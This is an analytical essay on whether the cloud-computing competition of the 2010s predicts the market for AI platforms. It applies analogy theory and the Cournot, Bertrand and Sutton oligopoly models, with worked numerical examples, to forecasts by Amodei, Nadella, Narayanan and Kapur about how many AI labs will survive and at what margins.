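# Is the cloud-computing competition of the 2010s a useful guide to the market for AI platforms?

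## What cloud and AI platforms sell, and how to test a comparison between them

Cloud computing is the renting of computers, storage and software over the internet. Companies sell it through cloud platforms, the three largest of which are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The industry calls their owners hyperscalers, because few other companies run data centres on that scale. As these companies competed during the 2010s, prices fell, most challengers left the market, and customers found it hard to switch suppliers.

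The competition among AI platforms looks similar to the cloud competition of the 2010s. AI platforms are the services through which customers use or build on a company's AI models. Many of the sellers are AI labs, companies that train their own leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI companies, investors and critics all cite the history of cloud to predict how this market will settle, but they draw opposite conclusions. To judge between them, a reader needs to know what cloud and AI platforms sell and when a similarity between two markets counts as evidence.

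### What the customer buys

In March 2006, a small company called CastingWords charged 42 cents per minute of audio to transcribe podcasts. It kept the recordings and transcripts on S3, a storage service that Amazon launched that month. Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006) lists CastingWords among the first users. Amazon charged 15 cents a month for each gigabyte stored and 20 cents for each gigabyte transferred, with no minimum. An hour of speech takes up roughly 60 megabytes in a common compressed format, so CastingWords could earn $25.20 for transcribing it and pay less than a cent a month to store the file.

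Cloud platforms also rent out raw machines. When Amazon began renting them later in 2006, it charged 10 cents an hour for each. Jeff Barr of AWS explained in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta* that until then a firm had to forecast its busiest day and pay in advance for enough equipment to handle it. A firm that guessed too high was left with idle hardware, and one that guessed too low had to turn visitors away from its site. A transcription firm with a backlog of files to convert could now run twenty machines for three hours and pay $6, the same as for one machine running sixty hours.

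With a managed database, the provider also installs, runs and repairs the software that stores records such as customers, orders and payments. Microsoft's *SQL Azure Database Now Generally Available* describes an early one, built on the company's existing database technology. The difference between a rented machine and a managed service matters commercially because software that a customer installs on a rented machine will usually run on a rival's machine too, while an application written around one provider's managed services may need rewriting before it works anywhere else.

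In 2006 CastingWords paid people it found through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe recordings. Today a business like it could buy much of that work from a model provider. Its software would send a rough transcript to a model through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program calls another) and receive a corrected one. The provider bills by the token, a small unit of text that is often only part of a word. At the ratio given in *Timeline of Claude*, about 75,000 words per 100,000 tokens, an hour's talk of some 9,000 words comes to about 12,000 tokens. Engineers call running a finished model *inference*, as distinct from *training*, the expensive process that produces the model.

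The firm has other ways to buy. With a monthly subscription, its staff can use a chat assistant without counting tokens. It could also give a job to an agent, a program that uses a model to work through many steps with other software, such as fetching the new recordings, transcribing them, looking up how the guests spell their names and sending the invoice. Or, instead of buying from an AI lab, it could download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) and rent a machine from a cloud platform to run it on.

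Mihir Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that when Netflix or Uber ran on AWS, Amazon supplied servers and the customers' own code did the reasoning, whereas the customers of an AI platform are "renting cognition". This distinction fits the transcription business well, since it once rented storage for its files and can now rent most of its product. It fits other customers less well. Fortune (2023) reported that the study-aid company Quizlet combined OpenAI's model with its own library of teaching material to make a tutor, and Quizlet still owned the library.

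### How the two markets opened

Amazon first used the name Amazon Web Services in 2002, for tools that gave outside developers access to its product data. Its cloud business began in 2006 with S3, launched on 14 March, and EC2, a machine rental service launched in August. Google followed in 2008 with App Engine, which ran customers' applications without requiring them to manage a machine. Microsoft unveiled Azure in October 2008, according to Digital Trends. It opened the service to paying customers in 21 countries on 1 February 2010 (Microsoft, *Windows Azure General Availability*, 2010).

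Azure also began as a place to run applications. Microsoft and Google did not offer raw machines until June 2012, when *Google Compute Engine launches, expanding Google’s cloud offerings* (Magnusson, 2012) announced Google's service. The field was still crowded. *Google Throws Hat into IaaS Ring* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2012) listed Rackspace, Verizon, IBM and Hewlett-Packard among the large competitors Google would face.

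OpenAI opened an API to its language models on 11 June 2020, an early date in the AI market that people often forget. The API was a general "text in, text out" service, and developers had to request access (OpenAI, 2020). ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and OpenAI let businesses build on the model behind it from 1 March 2023. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and Anthropic opened its own model, Claude, to customers by chat and API (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude*, 2023). Willison (2023), a programmer who keeps a running log of such releases, lists both under that date. Google now sells access to its Gemini models in the same way.

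Amazon therefore rented out raw machines for almost six years before Microsoft and Google did the same. Anthropic followed OpenAI sooner than that on either measure, arriving fifteen weeks after ChatGPT and two years and nine months after OpenAI's 2020 API.

The two markets also overlap. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT on Azure machines, and in 2023 Amazon announced plans to invest $4 billion in Anthropic. Harrison (2023), in *AI Is the Cloud Wars, Continued*, concluded from such deals that AI was more a continuation of the cloud industry than a new one. Where the same companies own both businesses, cloud's past affects AI's future directly, through money, contracts and customers. For the independent labs, the case for using cloud as a guide rests on similarities between the two markets.

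### When a likeness supports a prediction

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse worked out what an argument from analogy needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes her method, which starts with a two-column table comparing the familiar case with the new one. Matching features make up the positive analogy and differing features the negative analogy, terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy covers what is known about the familiar case but not yet known about the new one. A prediction claims that a feature from this last group also holds in the new case.

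However many similarities two cases share, they support a prediction only if they help explain the predicted outcome. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, and he inferred that they might support life. The similarities were real, but Reid had no account of how any of them produces life. Many comparisons between cloud and AI may have the same weakness. Both businesses need data centres, both charge by usage, and some of the same firms run them. These similarities help forecast profits only if they are what made cloud profitable.

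Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally linked to the outcome in the familiar case. She also required that the new case lack no essential feature of the familiar one. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but on her account the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Critics find both conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and correctly predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause connecting those properties to the attraction. But he concluded from his list only, "Let the experiment be made." Hesse also never defined "essential". The philosopher Paul Bartha's later version addresses this by starting from the prediction. The first step is to identify what connected the features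 to the outcome in the familiar case, and a difference is critical only if it breaks that connection. This rule is more usable for markets because one difference can invalidate a forecast about profits without affecting a forecast about the number of firms.

The table below applies the method to six features that economists commonly use to explain how a market settles. A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier.

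| Feature | Cloud platforms | AI platforms | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost structure | Heavy spending on data centres in advance; each extra request costs little by comparison | The same, plus repeated training of new models | Partly alike |
| Barriers to entry | Capital, and skill at running data centres worldwide | Capital and research skill, but a lab can rent its data centres, and anyone can offer open-weight models | Different |
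| Differentiation | Raw machines much alike; managed services distinct | Leading models much alike; products and agents less so | Alike so far |
| Switching costs | Low for raw machines; high for managed services | Low for tokens; unsettled for agents that hold a firm's records and routines | Not yet known |
| Product turnover | Same basic offer since 2006 | A new model can displace the last within months | Different |
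| Financing | Mainly the parent companies' other profits | Parents' profits, plus outside investors and lenders | Different |

Some of these entries need explaining. The comparison of costs depends largely on which costs an analyst counts. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before research and other overheads, so a lab can earn a healthy gross margin on inference and still lose money once it pays to train the next model. On product turnover, AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026) reports that EC2 grew from one type of rented machine to more than 1,200, while still offering computing capacity in minutes, paid for by use. By contrast, Anthropic replaced its first Claude with Claude 2 after four months. On financing, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) notes that outside money, much of it debt, is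 paying for AI's data centres.

Which rows matter depends on what is being forecast. Cost structure and barriers to entry matter most for how many firms survive. Differentiation and switching costs matter most for whether the survivors can charge more than their costs, and the evidence on AI is least settled in these rows. Financing and turnover affect risk. A firm that owes lenders, and whose model may be obsolete within the year, has less time to wait for demand than one that spends its own profits.

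### The choice of cloud as the precedent

All this assumes that cloud is the right case to start from, but other comparisons have been proposed. TechCentral's *AI spending now dwarfs the railway and dot-com booms* (2026) compares AI with those two booms. Ahamed (2026), a historian of finance, chooses the American railroad boom that ended in the crash of 1873, rather than the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s or the investment surge of the 1920s.

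The industry chosen for comparison strongly influences the conclusion. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, compares six industries that needed heavy investment: railroads, electricity, telecoms and fibre, commercial aviation, chip-making and cloud. In the first four, competition, regulation or interchangeable products left the builders with thin margins. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of revenue as net profit, and the fibre bust wiped out roughly $2 trillion of market value. Only cloud and chip-making avoided thin margins, and chip-making did so because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near-monopoly in the most advanced chips. An analyst who starts from cloud has picked one of the two exceptions and is inclined to expect healthy margins before looking at AI, while one who starts from airlines is inclined to expect thin ones.

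Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that required physical construction. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. This larger sample is a better starting point than a single favourite story, but a bust shows only that investors paid too much, not how many suppliers will be left or what they will charge customers. A market can crash and still leave a few very profitable firms.

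Narayanan and Kapur attribute the precedents' thin margins mainly to the economics of selling something interchangeable, while Kshirsagar attributes those in railroads, electricity and telecoms largely to regulators, who capped rates or kept the owners out of their customers' businesses. If Kshirsagar is right, thin margins need not carry over to AI, where no regulator caps the price of a token. Similarly, before using cloud's success as a guide to AI platforms, an analyst has to identify what caused it and check whether the same cause is present there.

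The cloud market suggests mechanisms to check one at a time in the market for AI platforms, using four questions. How many firms will go on selling leading models, and will they be the labs or the hyperscalers? How far will prices fall, and will they stop above the cost of serving customers? How hard will a business such as the transcription firm find it to leave its supplier once agents run its daily work? How much risk will AI companies take with investors' money and with the safety of what they release to keep their market position?

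## The view that AI will settle into a few profitable firms, as cloud did

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects three or perhaps four companies to keep selling leading AI models profitably. He gave his reasons in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), using cloud as his main example. Amodei runs one of the firms that would profit, and he raises money from investors who need to believe something similar. His argument is still the best place to start, because he explains what he thinks made cloud profitable.

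### High entry costs and few sellers

Amodei thinks monopolies usually come from network effects, which he does not see in AI. Facebook grew this way, as each new user made the service more useful to the others and so drew people to a single service. High entry costs instead produce a small group of firms. A newcomer to cloud might need $100 billion and would also have to learn everything the incumbents know about running the business. If it succeeded, the added competition would lower the profits that had attracted it. Investors can foresee this, so few fund the attempt. Cloud has therefore kept "three, maybe four" players, whose margins are "not astronomical, but they're not zero".

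Amodei expects AI firms to have an advantage over cloud platforms because their products differ more. He calls cloud very undifferentiated but says Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different types of coding. A customer who prefers one model's way of working has less reason to switch over a small price difference.

Even some critics of this view agree that network effects in AI are weak. Some legal scholars fear that a popular model will collect more data from its users, improve faster and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems in a virtual environment, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They argue that progress therefore depends on how many good environments a lab's engineers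 build, and that a large user base helps much less.

The evidence on entry costs is more mixed. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that even Apple chose to use Google's models rather than pay to develop its own. But Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months. They conclude that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. This fits Amodei's point about capital better than his point about expertise, since 17 months is a short time to acquire rare skills. Labs can also rent the data centres that a new cloud platform must build.

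### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Patel asked why the three leading labs were losing money if three firms are few enough to make a profit. Amodei answered with an example that used invented numbers. A lab spends $1 billion training a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, a gross margin of 75%. After the cost of training, the model has earned $2 billion. But that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the successor, so the company as a whole loses $7 billion.

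The loss comes from the tenfold rise in training costs. If the successor had also cost $1 billion, the company would have made a $2 billion profit. At a cost of $3 billion, it would have broken even. On these numbers, a lab that trains one new model a year makes a profit if its training costs grow less than threefold a year.

Published estimates of growth in training costs fall below that threshold. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites research that estimated the cost of training a leading model was growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario study, projects that the cost will rise from roughly $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, or by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2 a year. But these figures cover single training runs, and a lab also pays for experiments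 and failed attempts. Amodei's assumption that a model earns four times its training cost matters just as much, and a lab learns whether its next model will do so only after paying to train it.

Amodei's other example is a lab whose spending has levelled off. It pays $100 billion a year for compute, the processing capacity of data centres. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half to train new models, so its profit is $50 billion. However, it has to order the compute before it knows how much customers will want. If they use only $30 billion worth, revenue at the same rate is $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion, although its researchers have more compute than they planned for. If customers use $70 billion worth, the lab makes a profit of $110 billion, but its researchers have too little compute. Amodei therefore thinks a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated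 demand and a loss when it has overestimated it, and a large enough overestimate could bankrupt it.

Patel asked why a lab would stop at half, rather than train more and put off profit, if training makes better models. Amodei replied that the returns diminish. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion gives researchers only 1.4 times as much compute, and the lab might gain more by spending the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. This is plausible for a lab without close rivals. When rivals are close behind, a small improvement can decide which model customers choose, so the extra $20 billion may be worth spending on training.

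### Cournot competition

Both examples assume a healthy gross margin. Amodei's reason for expecting one is Cournot competition, which economists name after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Augustin Cournot. In this model of a market, a few firms each choose how much to supply, taking the others' output as given, and the price settles at the level that sells the total. (In the rival model, Bertrand competition, firms selling identical products choose prices instead, and two of them are enough to push the price down to cost.)

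Suppose the market price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity supplied, and each unit costs 20 to supply. Two of the three firms in the market supply 20 units each. If the third does the same, the price is 40, and the third firm earns 20 on each unit, or 400 in all. It could sell a twenty-first unit at 39, for a profit of 19, but this would lower the price of its other 20 units by 1 each, so it would lose 20 to gain 19. All three firms therefore stop at 20 units, and the price stays at twice the unit cost without any agreement among them.

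With n firms, each supplies 80/(n + 1) units and the price is 20 + 80/(n + 1). The last column of the table subtracts a fixed cost of 300, which each firm must pay to be in the market, as a lab must pay to train a model.

| Firms | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm before fixed cost | Profit per firm after fixed cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
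| 4 | 16 | 36 | 256 | −44 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 27.3 | 53 | −247 |

A fourth firm would stay out, even though each incumbent earns 400 before paying the fixed cost of 300. Its entry would lower the price to 36 and each firm's earnings before fixed costs to 256, so it would lose 44. The three incumbents therefore keep their profits of 100 each. If the fixed cost were 250, a fourth firm could enter and make a profit of 6. If it were 50, the market would have room for ten firms.

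Cournot's model suits AI in one important way, because labs commit to a quantity early. Amodei says it takes a year or two to build or reserve data centres. A lab with idle machines has a strong reason to undercut its rivals, but a lab whose machines are fully occupied has none, since it could not serve the customers it won. This may explain why descriptions of the market differ so much. In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra judged competition to be close to Bertrand's model, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the AI models, while in 2026 Amodei described gross margins as very positive. The number of leading labs had changed less than one would expect from that contrast, so counting firms is not enough to predict their margins.

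### Margins without a lead

Patel objected that a lab can charge only for the difference between its model and the best alternative. He suggested that a lab that stopped training would make a profit for two months, then lose its margin because it would no longer have the best model. If so, a lab can stay profitable only by continuing to improve its model.

Amodei disagreed, and brought up cloud in reply. Patel had asked about the quality of the alternatives, but Amodei answered about their number. In the Cournot example, all three firms make a profit though none is ahead, so Amodei is right that a firm can earn a margin without a lead. But it can do so only if nobody outside the group can offer something nearly as good for much less.

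Goldstein and Salib think outsiders can compete. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. Late in 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics say this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure has similar omissions, and that others can now use DeepSeek's method without redoing the research. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate the fixed cost of 300 in the table would fall to 37.5 in two years, which would leave room for twelve firms.

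Those twelve firms would be selling a model two years out of date, so the size of the threat depends on how many customers would accept one. Amodei says that advice to restart a faulty Mac may be worth a dollar or a few cents, while advice on how to rearrange a molecule might be worth tens of millions to a drug company. Old models can give the first kind of advice. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* forecasts a market like that for luxury cars, in which closed models remain better and can remain profitable, but only a minority of customers need them and open models do the routine work. In that case, Amodei could be right about the number of leading labs, and investors who expected those labs to serve the whole market could still lose money.

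### Rising training costs and the number of firms

Whether fewer firms survive as training gets more expensive depends on how fast the market grows and why the costs are rising. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), distinguished two kinds of sunk cost, or money a firm cannot recover once spent. An exogenous sunk cost is one that technology imposes, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. An endogenous sunk cost is one that firms choose to incur to win customers, such as advertising or research.

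When entry costs are exogenous, a bigger market supports more firms. In *The Biotechnology Sector*, Sheldon (2008) gives the number of firms under Cournot competition as the square root of S/σ, where S is buyers' fixed total spending and σ is the cost of entry. If S quadruples, the number of firms doubles, unless σ quadruples too, in which case the number stays the same. Goldstein and Salib rely on this ratio when they call training cheap, comparing a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with more than $13 billion in expected OpenAI revenue in 2025.

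Endogenous costs, by contrast, rise with the market, because each percentage point of a larger market is worth more and firms spend more to win it. Growth then stops adding firms. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested Sutton's theory across many industries and found support for most of its predictions. Much of the spending on AI training looks endogenous, since a company can offer a usable model for a few million dollars, but labs spend billions because they want the best one.

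In Sutton's model, the number of firms N in a very large market satisfies N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2, where γ measures how steeply the cost of quality rises. If a product twice as good costs four times as much to develop, γ is 2 and the formula gives 2.6 firms. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) works through an example with this value, in which the number of firms gradually falls from about 3.1 as the market grows. Buyers still gain, because quality improves by more than the price rises. If a product twice as good costs a thousand times as much to develop, γ is about 10 and the formula gives nearly seven firms.

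Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, which points towards seven. But γ should measure quality as customers value it, and a slightly higher test score may mean that an agent finishes a job instead of failing. Nobody has measured γ for AI this way. The theory supports a small number of leading firms but gives no particular reason to expect three or four.

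Sutton's model also gives less reason to expect profits. In it, firms enter and spend until the last of them only just recovers its outlay, so a market can have three sellers with high gross margins and nothing left after research. Under the demand that Sheldon assumes, each firm's gross margin is 1/N, or one-third of revenue when there are three firms. At that margin, the lab in Amodei's $100 billion example would break even, because it spends one-third of its revenue on training ($50 billion out of $150 billion). Amodei has it making $50 billion because he assumes a gross margin of two-thirds, which three firms could reach only if customers cared less about price or strongly preferred one model over another. His claim that models differ therefore matters more to the forecast than his brief treatment of it suggests.

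The same claim makes it harder to argue that the number of firms will stay small. As Sheldon explains, heavy research spending drives out rivals only when an advance in one line of research takes customers from firms pursuing other lines. Where firms follow separate lines and their products are poor substitutes, many can survive. If Claude and Gemini suit different customers, a specialist lab may find customers too. But general-purpose training puts specialists at a disadvantage, because one large training run can improve coding, drafting and scientific work together.

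The field has already widened once after investors thought it had closed. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, says that the cost of training had narrowed the field to five "finalists". New labs such as Thinking Machines and DeepSeek then appeared, claiming that talent mattered more than compute.

### AI that can build AI

Amodei himself raised another objection, that if AI models can make new AI models, the expertise needed to build them could spread to everyone and no longer be a barrier. He answered that this would turn the whole economy into a commodity business, not just AI labs. He also said it would come well after what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that can do the work of a large population of top experts.

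Patel doubted that the rest of the economy would be affected as quickly. He said that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence and that its methods already spread faster than almost any other technology. If he is right, labs could lose their margins while drug companies and banks still had theirs. Amodei expected the difference to be brief, because models that can build better models would soon speed up everything else.

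Even if automated researchers removed the expertise barrier, they would need chips and electricity, so the capital barrier would remain. Automated research could also reduce the number of firms, because a lab with the best automated researchers could keep them for its own use and pull further ahead with each model. Cloud is no guide to whether there would be more firms or fewer, because cloud services did not automate the research needed to improve them.

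### Other forecasts of several winners

The French lab Mistral expected a small group before Amodei did. It claimed in a leaked 2023 memo, quoted by the blogger tmychow in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, that "an oligopoly is shaping up". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reaches a similar conclusion from experience. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025, he recalled investors telling him in Azure's early days that Amazon's lead had already decided the cloud market.

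Nadella said in Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, recorded that November, that Microsoft had a much smaller share of cloud than it once had of the server market, yet the cloud business was orders of magnitude larger. He expected several winners in AI too. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Today's AI buildout is just a supercharged Cloud 2.0* that Nadella allowed one exception, in which a single model could win outright if it were the most widely used, saw all the data and learned continuously from it. Nadella thought that very unlikely. He has an interest in the answer because Microsoft, according to ProMarket, supplies the platform around whichever model a customer of its Foundry service chooses.

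Nadella disagrees with Amodei about who will make the money. He told Patel that a company that builds a leading model may suffer a "winner's curse", because its work is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. He expects there will always be a fairly capable open model. A company could adapt it if it had its own data and the software that connects a model to people's work, and Microsoft has plenty of both.

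## The view that AI models are a commodity and cloud was an exception

Narayanan and Kapur, who study technology policy at Princeton, share Nadella's doubts about selling models. They expect AI to transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but they think the labs will keep little of the value it creates if they sell only tokens. Amodei attributes cloud's profits to the small number of sellers, whereas Narayanan and Kapur think cloud escaped thin margins by becoming more like software. They expect the labs to try to do the same.

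### What cloud took from software

Infrastructure businesses need huge investment, spend little on each extra unit and sell a standard product that other firms turn into something more valuable. In most of the industries that Narayanan and Kapur compare, the builders ended up with thin margins or failed. Enterprise software, such as sales, payroll and accounting programs, has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because an extra copy costs nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and the product stays useful long enough to spread its development cost over many years. A lab that sells tokens has none of these advantages in full, since each answer uses computing power, customers can change models easily, and a model may be out of date within months.

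Cloud also began as infrastructure. On this view, it avoided becoming a commodity because providers made it hard for customers to leave, through managed services, egress fees (charges for moving data out) and committed-spend contracts (discounts in exchange for a minimum spend).

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) describes computing power as a mostly undifferentiated product and attributes cloud's profits instead to barriers to entry, namely the scale of a worldwide network and the money needed to fill it with chips. If this is right, a firm can earn good profits on a commodity as long as few others can afford to sell it. Margins on rented machines, which customers can leave easily, would help test this explanation, but Amazon reports only one profit figure for all of AWS.

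### A model is a file

Barriers to entry may protect AI labs less than they protect cloud platforms. In 2023 Benn Stancil, who writes about the data industry, predicted that AI would follow "a nearly identical trajectory" to cloud. He withdrew the prediction in *This is why we can't have nice things*, after the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Moonshot said it matched leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on some key tasks.

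A company launching a new cloud platform has to buy, ship, wire, power and secure the machines, so it can't surprise Amazon. Stancil writes that "an AI model is a file", which a lab can develop quietly and post overnight. Distillation, or training a new model on the output of an existing one, makes catching up even cheaper. He therefore compares labs to film studios, which spend heavily on a release, earn a lot from it for a month and then need another hit.

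An open-weight release spares a newcomer the cost of training a model, but the newcomer still has to buy or rent computing power to serve customers. It then sells the same model as everyone else who downloaded it. Price competition should be strongest among these sellers, and it also limits what a lab can charge for a closed model that is only slightly better.

Gertz and Kilcrease cite an estimate that open-weight models have about 30% of the market and cost roughly 90% less than closed equivalents. Customers who choose closed models evidently see some advantage in paying more, even if it is only convenience.

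### Bertrand competition and who survives it

Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling inference meets the conditions for ruinous price competition unusually well. The leading models perform alike, and customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. Apple, by contrast, protects its margins by selling qualities that no benchmark measures. The labs' costs are similar because new methods spread quickly. Any lab can serve the whole market, whereas railroads often had local monopolies. Labs can change prices freely, and cheaper models make collusion unlikely to work. Routing software lets customers switch models easily.

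These are close to the assumptions of Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model. In it, each firm names a price, customers buy from the cheapest, and that firm supplies everything they order. Suppose the three firms from the Cournot example compete this way, with the same demand (P = 100 − Q), unit cost (20) and fixed cost (300).

At the Cournot price of 40, each firm sells 20 units and earns 400 before its fixed cost. A firm that cuts its price to 39 takes every customer, sells 61 units and earns 1,159. Its rivals must then cut their prices or sell nothing, and the cuts stop only at 20, where the price equals the cost of one more unit. Customers then buy 80 units, but each firm loses its fixed cost of 300, as it would if there were only two firms.

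Stiglitz (1987) showed in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* that Bertrand competition can leave a single firm charging the monopoly price, so AI may not end up with many labs earning thin margins. If one firm is already in the market, a second can foresee that its entry would push the price down to cost, leaving it unable to recover even a small entry cost. It stays out, and the first firm charges the monopoly price. In the example, this price is 60, and the monopolist keeps 1,300 after its fixed cost. Customers pay more than the 40 that three Cournot firms would charge, because fear of a price war keeps other firms out.

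Stiglitz found that a legal minimum price could help customers. In the example, a minimum of 28.4 would let two firms cover their fixed costs, so both would enter and customers would pay 28.4 instead of 60. He doubted that such a policy would suit many real markets.

Labs often commit money before they know what their rivals will do. If two firms decide at the same moment, in one possible equilibrium each enters with a probability that leaves both with zero expected profit. With these numbers the probability is 81%, so there is a 66% chance that both enter and both lose 300. Bertrand's model therefore allows several labs to lose money at once, but not for long. A lab has to pay for training again with each new model and has no reason to if the last one earned nothing above its running costs, so labs would drop out until one was left.

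That lab could charge a monopoly price only for work that open models did badly. A company with other profits might also keep selling models at cost because they helped it sell something else. In that case the last rival could stay in the market and prices could stay low, though nobody would make money from the models themselves.

### The $16–32 trillion calculation

Narayanan and Kapur consider a milder outcome, in which the industry earns a net margin of 5%, and ask whether high volume could make up for the low margin. They use estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering this over five years would take $0.8–1.6 trillion a year in profit. They calculate that a 5% margin would then require annual revenue of $16–32 trillion, the upper end of which is about a quarter of today's world GDP.

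The division is correct, but the calculation appears to count the investment twice. Net margin is the share of revenue left after all costs, including depreciation, the annual charge that spreads the price of equipment over its working life. An airline with a net margin of 3% has already deducted that year's share of the price of its aircraft. Similarly, a company that writes off its data centres over five years and still reports a profit is recovering what it paid for them.

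If running costs instead took 50% of revenue, depreciation 45% and profit 5%, annual revenue would need to be about $1.8–3.6 trillion, one-ninth of the published range. The upper figure is still nearly 3% of world GDP.

The five-year period may also be too long. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, although companies depreciate them over five or six. If everything had to be replaced after three years, the revenue needed would rise to about $3.0–5.9 trillion. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so this estimate overstates the effect.

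The corrected figures make the investment easier to recover at a 5% net margin, but they do not help a lab in full Bertrand competition, where the price covers only the cost of producing one more token and extra volume contributes nothing to fixed costs.

### How different the models need to be

Bertrand's result assumes that customers care only about price. Economists call differentiation between products vertical when customers agree which product is better, and horizontal when they disagree, as when one programmer prefers Claude and another prefers GPT. A vertical advantage disappears when a rival catches up, while a horizontal one can last even if no firm is ahead.

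*Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) describes a standard model of horizontal differentiation. A number between 0 and 1 measures how readily customers substitute one product for another, where 1 means the products are identical. The table applies the paper's formulas to the three firms in the example.

| Substitutability | Price | Profit per firm before fixed cost | Profit per firm after fixed cost of 300 |
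|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | −300 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 109 | −191 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 340 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 600 | 300 |

All three firms break even when substitutability is about 0.73 and the price is about 31. Customers in this model also buy more in total when the products differ, which adds to profits. Moderate differences in style would be enough to keep the firms from losing money, but slight ones would not. Polo shows that, in general, weaker price competition leaves room for more firms.

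The best evidence on how customers choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many labs' models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some new models mainly took users from rivals, while others mainly attracted new users. Many applications used several models at once (multi-homing). Fradkin concluded that models differ in overall quality and in ways that customers value differently, and that labs have some power over prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, concluded that models are "not yet a commodity", having found that demand responded little to price and that many nearly free models attracted few users.

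Loyal customers are hard to find on OpenRouter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that the buyers there are developers who want to be able to switch, and that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent. If even these buyers pay extra for some models, the models are probably not interchangeable.

However, expensive models are usually better, so a weak link between price and use across models does not show what would happen if one lab raised its price while equally good rivals held theirs. The fact that developers use several models is also ambiguous evidence. They may do so because each model is best at something, but they can also easily drop one that becomes too expensive.

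### Computing power ordered in advance

Even identical models can sell above cost if the labs cannot serve everyone who wants one. *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) studies two firms that first build capacity and then compete on price as Bertrand described. It proves that the firms build enough capacity to produce the Cournot quantities and charge the Cournot price. *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes* (Boccard and Wauthy, 2000) extends the result to more than two firms.

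To see why, suppose the unit cost of 20 in the example is the cost of building capacity, and using that capacity costs nothing more. Each of the three firms builds 20 units, and at a price of 40 they sell everything. A firm that cuts its price to 39 attracts customers it cannot serve, and its revenue falls from 800 to 780. A firm that raises its price to 41 sells only 19 units, and its revenue falls to 779. Neither change raises revenue, so the price stays at twice the unit cost.

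A lab is in a similar position if, as Amodei says, it must order computing power a year or two before customers use it. Kreps and Scheinkman found that their result holds even when most costs come later, in production, as long as extra capacity costs something.

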